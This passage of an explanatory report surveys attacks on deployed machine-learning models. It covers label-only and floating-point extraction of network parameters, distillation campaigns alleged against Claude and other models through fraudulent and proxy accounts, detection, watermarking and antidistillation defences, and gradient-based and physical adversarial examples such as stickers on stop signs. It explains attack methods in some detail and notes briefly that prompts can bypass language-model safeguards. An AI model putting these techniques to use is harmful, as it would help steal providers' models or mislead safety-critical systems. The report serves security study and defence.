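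For example, a network might have two inputs, *a* and *b*, and a single hidden neuron that computes max(0, 3*a* − *b* − 6), which the network doubles to get its output. With *b* at zero, the output stays at zero until *a* reaches 2, then rises by 6 for each unit of *a*. Just past that point, raising *b* lowers the output by 2 per unit. From the two slopes, 6 and −2, the attacker can tell that the neuron's weights are in the ratio 3 to −1, and the point where the output starts to rise gives the bias relative to those weights. The attacker doesn't need their absolute size, because doubling the neuron's weights and bias and halving the weight applied to its result leaves the output unchanged.

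In a larger network, many neurons contribute to the slope at once, so the attacker measures only how the slope changes when one neuron switches on or off. This gives that neuron's weights up to an unknown sign. The attacker then works out the sign, which tells them which side of the jump the neuron is active on. Once they know the first layer, they can calculate what it passes to the second and attack that layer in the same way.

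These attacks need exact numerical outputs, often to 64-bit precision. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues set out to compute a model's parameters from its output labels alone.

The label of the logistic regression above changes where 2*a* − *b* + 0.5 = 0. An attacker who sees only the labels can vary one input while holding the other at zero, and will find that the label flips at *a* = −0.25 and at *b* = 0.5. From this, the attacker can work out that the two weights and the bias are in the ratio 4 to −2 to 1. The attacker can't determine their overall scale from labels, because a model with all three numbers doubled would give the same labels.

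In a ReLU network, the boundary between two labels, such as "dog" and "car", is flat until it reaches a point where a neuron switches on or off, and it usually bends there. The attacker follows the boundary to find these bends, which provide the same kind of information as the jumps in slope. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues reported extracting 935,370 parameters from a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. Earlier attacks that used only labels had worked on networks with at most four hidden neurons.

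That figure overstates what an outsider could have done. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that the experiments on trained networks found the signs with a program that had access to the networks' internal states. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues later added a demonstration that used labels at every step, but on a network with artificially constructed weights.

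Ito and colleagues found a way to recover the signs from data the attacker has already collected, with few or no extra queries. In a test on a network with five hidden layers, their method got 506 of 510 signs right, whereas the older method got 337 right from the same data. They then carried out the whole attack using only labels, on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, or about 14,000 parameters if they take the usual 784 pixels as input. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random noise inputs, but this doesn't directly show how well they agree on real images.

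Depth makes label-only extraction harder. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito and colleagues examine neurons that are on for almost every input. An attacker has to see a neuron switch on or off to measure it, and for these neurons, finding a switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. A single such neuron can block the rest of the attack. They proposed a possible workaround but didn't test it, because they found none of these neurons in their networks.

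Other researchers have made the attacks faster or extended them to new designs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up a slow step by several orders of magnitude and applies the result to LeNet-5, a small early image-recognition network. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know a convolutional network's design in advance. In such a network, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, so most of its recovered weights are zero. The positions of the nonzero weights reveal the size of the patch and how far it moves between neurons. The team recovered the design of every network it tested, from either raw outputs or labels.

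### Why these attacks don't reach large language models

In the exact attacks, the attacker changes an input by tiny amounts and observes the output to find the exact point at which a neuron switches. This doesn't work on a language model that accepts only whole tokens, because the attacker can't submit an input halfway between "tea" and "milk".

Language models also have a different internal design. Carlini and colleagues note that these models generally use activation functions other than ReLU and contain parts that the exact attacks can't handle, such as attention, which lets a model combine information from different places in a text. Language model APIs also return scores with limited precision. A language model with 7 billion parameters has about 7,500 times as many parameters as the network that Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues attacked, and about 500,000 times as many as the networks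 that Ito and colleagues copied from labels alone.

Each of these obstacles would be serious alone. Faster methods for small networks do little to remove them, so the size of the largest networks extracted in this research is a poor guide to the risk for commercial language models.

### What current interfaces still reveal

Providers now differ widely in what they return. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, list the options for several APIs:

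| API | Probabilities returned |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | None |
| Anthropic Claude | None |
| Azure OpenAI | Top 5 |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | Top 20 |
| Google Gemini | Top 20 |

The list doesn't cover logit bias, so it doesn't show which of these APIs are still vulnerable to the attack on the final layer. A customer who sees the top 20 log-probabilities but can't change which tokens are among them will have a much harder time filling in the table **Q**.

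The newest attack, described in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026), needs to set a logit bias but doesn't need to see any probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10. Earlier attacks therefore recovered only the differences between logits. Chen and Gong found that rounding also reveals the number added to all of them.

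A computer that stores three significant digits can represent 90.4 but has to round 100.4 to 100. Suppose two tokens have logits of 98 and 97, and the attacker adds a bias of 2 to the first and 3.4 to the second. The totals should be 100 and 100.4, but the computer stores both as 100, and the model chooses the first token if the software breaks ties in its favour. If the logits had been 88 and 87, the same biases would have given 90 and 90.4, and the model would have chosen the second token. The difference between the logits is 1 in both cases, but the attacker can tell from the chosen token which pair the model produced. Real computers use binary numbers with far more digits, but the gap between neighbouring numbers they can store still doubles at each power of two.

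Chen and Gong tested the method on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, running on three popular serving programs (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp). On each program, they recovered the exact logits of two selected tokens for all 128 test inputs, averaging about 118 API calls per input. They also reconstructed the complete final layer of a tiny model (512 rows and 64 columns), up to the usual unknown matrix **G**, using only the tokens the model chose. Each extraction used at least 1.37 million token choices.

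Rounding contributed little to that reconstruction. The missing numbers are equivalent to one extra row of 64 values, compared with 32,768 in the whole layer, and about 98% of the token choices were used to measure ordinary differences between logits. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, measuring those differences would take about 1.5 billion queries, even at the 3.7 queries per token that Carlini and colleagues achieved.

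Chen and Gong did not test any commercial API. Their method assumes that the same prompt always produces exactly the same logits, but in their own tests, changing the number of requests processed together shifted the logits slightly. A busy commercial service may therefore be harder to attack. The fix takes little computation. If the software subtracts the largest logit from all the others before it adds the bias, the missing number disappears before rounding can reveal it. In the researchers' tests, this removed every difference they had observed and changed none of the model's choices under 9,216 random biases.

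None of these attacks on language models works if an API returns only text and accepts no logit bias. Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings might leak logits too, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. An attacker can also estimate a token's probability by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting how often the token appears. For a probability of 0.09, 10,000 answers would give an estimate accurate to about 0.003, and each further decimal place would take about 100 times as many answers. Most tokens in a large vocabulary are so unlikely after any given prompt that they would never appear.

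## Copying a model's behaviour by querying it at scale

An API that returns only text protects a model's weights fairly well, but a customer can collect the model's answers and train a second model to give similar ones. This technique, called distillation, gives the customer the weights of a new model that behaves in some respects like the original, even though the original weights never leave the provider's computers.

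Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is controversial when a company does it to a competitor's model, often through accounts the competitor would have refused to open.

### Training a student on a teacher's answers

Engineers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. The student usually starts as a pretrained model that already handles language well, so the distiller only has to add the skills the student lacks.

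The distiller first chooses queries that cover those skills. The queries may come from public collections of problems, from real users or from another model that writes questions. The distiller then sends them to the teacher, stores the answers and throws out the bad ones. Bad answers are easy to identify in mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a known solution, and in coding, where it can run the code.

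Finally, the distiller trains the student to give the teacher's answers a higher probability. If the teacher's probabilities are visible, the student can learn from all of them. For a query *x* and the tokens *y* written so far, training minimises

*L* = − Σₜ Σᵥ *p*(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) · ln *q*(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

where *p* is the teacher's probability for token *v* at position *t* and *q* is the student's. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) popularised this approach in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. If only the text is visible, training minimises

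*L* = − Σₜ ln *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

which counts only the token that the teacher chose.

The toy model gives "tea", "milk" and "sand" probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A student that gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a loss of about 0.90 under the first formula. The lowest possible loss is about 0.83, which the student reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's. Under the second formula, a single answer of "tea" gives a loss of 0.69 and pushes the student towards "tea" alone. But if the distiller asks many times, about 67 answers in 100 will be "tea" and 24 will be "milk", and the average loss will be about the same as under the first formula.

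Hiding the teacher model's token probabilities makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it, because the student model can still be trained on the teacher's text. Training on text is also more convenient, because the student can use a different token vocabulary from the teacher's.

A distiller can also use the teacher as the grader in reinforcement learning, where the student writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The teacher's responses may then contain only a numerical score.

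### Accuracy and fidelity

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways of judging a copy. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong.

Suppose the original model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A copy that answers all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity. A copy that repeats every answer, including the mistakes, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity.

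A competitor who wants a good product cares about accuracy and would prefer not to copy the original's mistakes. Someone who plans to attack the original needs fidelity, which means the copy's outputs match the original's, including its mistakes. An input that fools the copy is useful to the attacker only if it also fools the original. Training rarely gives perfect fidelity, since random starting weights and the order of the examples make two copies behave differently even when they are trained on the same data. Solving for the parameters, where possible, avoids this problem.

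### Style, knowledge and reasoning

Early evidence suggested that imitating a language model produced a copy that sounded more capable than it was. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

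But tests of knowledge and problem-solving showed that the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and the raters often missed the factual errors. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models would gain more from building better base models than from collecting more imitation data.

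Training on the outputs of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, can transfer much of their ability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same base model reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning instead, without R1's examples.

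DeepSeek owned the teacher in that experiment, but an outsider can get a similar effect with far less data. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, trained an open 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Google Gemini model. Its score on the AIME, which has only 30 problems, rose from 8 solved (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%) before the researchers applied a separate method that makes the model think for longer.

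These results don't fully contradict the 2023 finding. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), students trained on reasoning examples with wrong final answers scored only 3.2 percentage points lower than students trained on correct ones. Shuffling or deleting the reasoning steps lowered scores much more. The students apparently already had most of the mathematics they needed and were learning how to work through a problem, such as when to check a step or try another route.

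Distillation therefore helps most when the student is already strong and lacks a way of working that the teacher can demonstrate. It is a poor way to transfer a large body of facts. The companies accused of unauthorised distillation all build capable base models, so they are well placed to benefit.

### The campaigns against Claude

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

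| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, agents that use tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

DeepSeek has attracted most of the public attention, but it accounts for only about 1% of these exchanges. Its requests may still have been disproportionately useful. Some had Claude grade answers against a rubric, making it act as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Others gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led there. That reasoning may not match how the model reached the answer, but it can still serve as training data.

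Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Independent evidence would be useful because Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and used the announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

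Other American developers made similar complaints that month. In a letter to members of a House committee, OpenAI said that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models through "new, obfuscated methods" (Defense One, 2026). According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini models (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

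*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a later, larger campaign of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026, after Anthropic had announced its new defences.

The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. The Alibaba figures average about 1,150 per account, or 26 a day over 45 days. A programmer who works with an AI assistant can easily send that many requests, so a per-account limit low enough to stop a campaign of this size would also inconvenience many honest customers.

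The data would also have been cheap for a company that can afford to train a large model. If each answer had 2,000 tokens and the price was $15 per million tokens, all 28.8 million answers would cost about $860,000, before any reseller discount and excluding the charge for input.

### False accounts and proxy resellers

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A developer there that wants to copy Claude by querying it has to hide its identity and spread millions of requests thinly enough to avoid notice.

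Many attackers buy access from proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts and resell access to them. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When a provider bans an account, the network replaces it. Anthropic says fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for students and teachers, security researchers and start-ups, where it has since tightened its checks.

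The three US agencies whose advisory appears below call these resellers "transfer stations". The agencies also describe companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A flat monthly price makes heavy use cheap, and spreading that use across many subscriptions keeps each one under its limit. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies single out the developer StepFun for organising access around pools of employee accounts.

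Distillers can also send requests through a legitimate intermediary. Large cloud companies sell access to developers' models, and aggregators offer many companies' models through one account. The model's developer may then see only the intermediary's name, especially if the aggregator removes user details. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* that some distillers run central systems that route each request according to availability and remaining quota. If a provider blocks one route, the system switches to another.

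Some of these accounts may use stolen keys, but a distiller can get the same answers by paying for an account opened under a false name.

### The memorandum and the advisory

The US government took up the companies' complaint on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in it that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models on an industrial scale. The memorandum committed the administration to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

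Uren thought these commitments were reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese laboratories, and compared them with two decades of ineffective American responses to intellectual property theft. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad and sent a formal message to Beijing.

Asia Times reports that Kratsios wrote in the memorandum that models made through distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) reports that he also argued their abilities may not last as providers get better at detecting distillation.

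On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (joint cybersecurity advisory AA26-251A). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and described the methods. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

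The agencies name the models that each company used and the skills it wanted. They say, for example, that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

Some of these details are hard to reconcile with public release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the 12 came out later, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the stated period. The agencies may mean later versions that DeepSeek released under the same names. If so, the list provides little evidence about how DeepSeek built the original models.

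The list for Moonshot also has odd entries. GPT-oss-20b is an open model that anyone may download, so nobody needs a false account to distil it. "Nano Banana" is a nickname for a Google image model that the agencies also list under its official name. These slips don't disprove the main accusation, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists closely, so any single entry may be unreliable.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already explained in its V3 technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. At the prices assumed above, the 150,000 Claude answers that Anthropic counted would have cost about $4,500, so including such data would change the total very little unless DeepSeek bought vastly more than Anthropic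 saw. The agencies' objection makes more sense if the "true cost" includes what American companies spent on developing the abilities in the first place.

### Denials, law and the share of progress

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House accusations "pure slander". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that embassy spokesman Liu Chang also rejected the September advisory, calling its claims a deliberate attack on Chinese AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory.

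The agencies write that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but they do not accuse it of running them. SecureWorld points out that the advisory contains no direct evidence that the state directed them.

Even if the companies did what the agencies describe, they may not have broken the law. No general law forbids distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic contractually restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, but these restrictions are hard to enforce against a foreign company that signed up under a false name. Anthropic's February complaint, quoted in Fortune (2026), was based on its terms of service and regional restrictions. US copyright law offers little help because it protects only works with a human author. Osmonbekov (2026) adds that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

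A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April would fill part of this gap. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to identify the companies responsible and the networks that supply fraudulent accounts, publish a list of attackers, and consider trade restrictions. It would allow, but not require, the president to impose sanctions.

American companies are in an awkward position when they complain about distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that they face lawsuits from artists, authors and news organisations over their own training data. A critic can fairly ask why copying a model's answers should be worse than copying a novelist's books. The companies can reply that using false identities to get around a refusal of service is wrong in itself, but that argument is about how the distillers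 got access and doesn't show that the companies own the answers.

Distillation's contribution to China's progress is even more disputed. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job notices and government documents, which show increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

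The available numbers can't settle this, because they count exchanges, and nobody outside the companies knows which answers ended up in which training run or how much they helped. A thousand well-chosen examples can noticeably improve a model's mathematics. Millions of routine coding requests may only have helped staff with their daily work, and the agencies themselves report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how much any particular laboratory relies on distillation.

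The timing of releases also doesn't settle whether a company depends on a rival's answers. DeepSeek has written that its V4 model trails the best models by three to six months. A company that depends on a rival's answers would trail by about that much because it has to wait for the rival to release a model, but a company that works independently with fewer chips might too.

The agencies' "critical core" claim therefore goes further than their published evidence. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are good evidence that the companies found the American models' answers valuable. To show that the companies couldn't have made similar progress without those answers, someone would have to train comparable models with and without them. DeepSeek's comparison on its 32-billion-parameter model suggests that the difference could be large for a small student model.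 It doesn't show the same for a company's largest model, because the company has no stronger model of its own to train it on.

### Finding distillation in ordinary traffic

Early detectors looked for unusual queries. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) measured the distance between each query a client sent to an image classifier and that client's earlier queries. For ordinary clients, these distances follow a bell curve. Extraction attacks at the time used artificial images spaced at regular intervals, which distorted the curve. PRADA detected every attack the researchers tried, with no false alarms.

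That result doesn't carry over well to today's campaigns. When a distiller sends real programming tasks to a language model, each query looks normal. PRADA also checks each client separately, so a distiller can spread queries across thousands of accounts and keep each one below the detection threshold.

Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. A request to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing link the accounts. Anthropic has also trained classifiers to recognise requests meant to draw out a model's reasoning.

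The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend similar checks. They advise providers to compare each subscription's usage with its price, and to look for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, since most people start slowly. They also suggest looking more closely at any individual's subscription that runs at the volume of a large business.

A distiller can spread requests over several providers so that no single company sees the whole campaign. Just Security reports that American developers share some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but hold back because they aren't sure what competition law lets them share. The article proposes official guidance like US regulators' 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information. This would be a modest change with a clear benefit, because a list of fraudulent accounts reveals little about a company's prices or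 products.

Even a good detector can flag mostly honest customers if distillers are rare. Suppose a hypothetical provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to distillers. If its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts, it will flag 23,750 distillers and 99,750 honest customers, so about four in five flagged accounts will be innocent. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 30% would still be innocent.

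### Answers that spoil the copy

A provider that can't block every distiller can try to make its model's answers less useful for training. The simplest measure is to withhold the model's reasoning, or show only a summary, because student models learn best from the reasoning. Distillers have responded by asking models to reconstruct it, as in the DeepSeek requests that Anthropic described.

Another approach is to give decoy answers to suspicious queries. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2020), Kariyappa and Qureshi built an image classifier that measures how closely a query resembles the data it normally handles and returns a wrong prediction if the match is poor. This lowered the accuracy of attackers' copies by up to 40%, while accuracy for ordinary users fell by less than 0.5%. The method depends on attackers sending unusual queries, so it has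 the same weakness as PRADA.

Honeypot answers are meant to change a copy in a way the model's owner can detect. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the last layer of an image classifier with one whose output probabilities plant a hidden backdoor in any model trained on them. The owner can later test a suspected copy by giving it the input that triggers the backdoor. The owner could also use a backdoor to disrupt the copy, which would endanger people who use it without knowing where it came from.

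Watermarks can provide evidence with less risk. A watermarked language model slightly favours certain words according to a secret rule, and a student model trained on its output picks up some of that preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected such training with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. This could help prove a case that now depends on the provider's private logs, though it doesn't prevent copying.

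*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) goes further and tries to make reasoning text harmful to a student without making it much worse for a reader. For each possible next token *i*, the method adjusts the model's usual score:

*s*ᵢ = ln *p*ᵢ + λ · Δᵢ

Here Δᵢ estimates how much training on that token would harm a stand-in student's performance, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The provider uses a stand-in because it has no access to the real student.

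Suppose two words would continue a sentence almost equally well, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9. The model would normally choose the second about 47% of the time. If that word is worse for a student and the method adds 1 to its score, the model chooses it about 71% of the time. A clearly wrong word with a score of −3 would stay below 1% even with the same boost. These small changes can add up over a long chain of reasoning.

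In tests on mathematics problems, students learned considerably less from these answers than from ordinary ones produced by a teacher of similar accuracy. But a stronger setting also makes the teacher less accurate for every customer who receives the altered text. The tests used small open models, so the results don't show how well the method would work against a company that filters its data and combines several teachers.

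The NSA, CISA and FBI want providers to alter answers only for suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, the agencies suggest shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or variations in style. They want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any change, but not suspected distillers, because they could switch to another account if they knew.

The Next Web objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way of knowing. The false-alarm arithmetic makes this objection serious. A blocked customer can complain, prove their identity and get the account back, whereas a customer who receives shallower reasoning may act on a bad answer. SecureWorld adds that any heavy user may wonder whether their answers are being degraded now that the recommendation is public.

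The suggested changes aren't equally harmful to innocent customers, though. A different but correct line of reasoning does them little harm, and a change of style does almost none, but shallower reasoning could lead to a faulty program or a missed error in a contract. Proxy networks increase that risk because they mix distillation requests with other customers' requests, so a provider that degrades a whole account affects both.

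A provider that secretly gives distillers worse answers may not fool them for long. The agencies report that distillers already run quality checks to detect countermeasures. A distiller can send the same problems through a suspected account and a new one, then compare the scores. Ordinary customers are unlikely to do this, so the worse answers could fool them for longer. If the provider instead asks a suspicious account for proof of identity, it reveals its suspicion, but it also gives a wrongly suspected customer a chance to correct the mistake.

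## Changing behaviour through inputs, surroundings and fine-tuning services

An attacker can make a deployed model misbehave without altering the provider's stored weights. A model's output depends on its input as well as its weights, and people outside the provider control much of that input. They include the customer who types a question, anyone who can put a poster in front of a camera, and the author of a web page that an application reads. Some providers also fine-tune copies of their models on customers' data.

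### How gradients reveal misleading inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a classifier may label an altered photograph of a dog as a car, even though people still see a dog. White-box access makes such changes easy to find, because the attacker can use the weights to calculate which way to adjust every pixel.

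A simple image classifier can multiply each number in an image by a weight and add up the results to get a score. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who knows the weights can increase the score by raising each number that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering each number that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change is too small to see and adds 0.0001 to the score, but together the changes add about 27. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.05.

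Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker with the weights can still compute the gradient, which lists how much a tiny change to each input number would change the model's error. Backpropagation, the method that developers use to train networks, produces the whole list in one backward pass. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step:

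*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, *L* the model's error and ε the size of the change to each number. Later attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who can only send queries can't compute the gradient but can estimate it. The simplest way is to change one number in the image, see how the returned probability changes, and repeat for every other number. For the photograph above, a single step would take more than 268,000 queries. Better methods change all the numbers at once in random patterns and combine the results into a rough gradient, using far fewer queries.

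In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how many queries an attack needs. They attacked a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave a specific wrong label chosen in advance.

| What the attacker sees | Successful attacks | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
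| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | About 2.7 million |

When the model returns only labels, the attacker has to estimate a score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the model still returns the wanted label. Hiding the probabilities raised the number of queries needed by a factor of about 230 but didn't prevent the attack. The provider has a better chance of detecting the queries, since few honest customers send thousands of nearly identical images.

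An attacker can avoid most of these queries with a substitute model. The attacker trains or downloads a model that does the same task, uses its gradients to construct inputs, and tries those inputs on the real target. They often work there too, an effect researchers call transfer, because models trained for the same task tend to rely on similar features and so share some weaknesses.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a substitute model on the labels returned by a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. The hosted model misclassified 84.24% of the inputs they designed using the substitute. The same approach misled models hosted by Amazon and Google 96.19% and 88.94% of the time, respectively.

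The attacker makes the set of queries needed to train the substitute only once, whereas a query-only search must start again for each image. The victim also sees much less of the preparation. MITRE lists the training of stand-in models under "AI Attack Staging" and notes that such work is hard to counter when attackers do it offline.

An attacker can't be sure an input will transfer to the target model before trying it. Handwritten digits are an easy case for transfer, and forcing one particular wrong answer on an unseen model is harder than causing any error. An attacker who copies the target to craft these inputs therefore needs fidelity, meaning that the copy gives the same answers as the target, more than accuracy, meaning that its answers are correct.

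Developers can make a model more resistant to adversarial examples by training it on them with their correct labels, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Language models have a comparable weakness, since carefully worded prompts can sometimes bypass their safeguards.

### Altered signs and surroundings

The attacks above assume that the attacker can set each pixel exactly. With what ATLAS calls physical environment access, the attacker changes the scene, and the victim's own camera or microphone records it. Distance, angle, lighting and the camera alter a printed pattern before it reaches the model. The attacker therefore designs the pattern to work on average over many simulated views, which usually makes it larger and more visible than a change to a digital image.

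In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign to fool a road-sign classifier to which they had full access. In photographs taken from several angles and from 5 to 40 feet away (about 1.5 to 12 metres), the classifier read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit every time. When the researchers filmed the sign from a car approaching from about 250 feet away, the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames they tested.

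Their target was a research model that judged one image at a time. Tests on commercial cars have given mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that printed, altered speed-limit signs consistently misled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, even though the attackers had no access to its internal workings.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks that had transferred between research models also worked on four car models sold in the United States. They used publicly available substitute models to design stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars. Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

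One likely reason is that commercial systems, as Wang and colleagues found, keep a detected sign in memory until the driver no longer needs it, for example because the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work every time the car could detect the sign, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to read a sign, and an attack succeeds 84.8% of the time, as in the stop-sign experiment. The chance that it succeeds all 20 times is 0.848²⁰, or about 4%. If the system instead accepts a false sign 15.2% of the time, it would accept it at least once in 96% of approaches. Real frames aren't independent, because a sticker that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the true gap between 4% and 96% would be smaller.

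Wang and colleagues re-examined older attacks with measures that account for this memory. Some attacks that had seemed to succeed 50% to 90% of the time succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even with white-box access.
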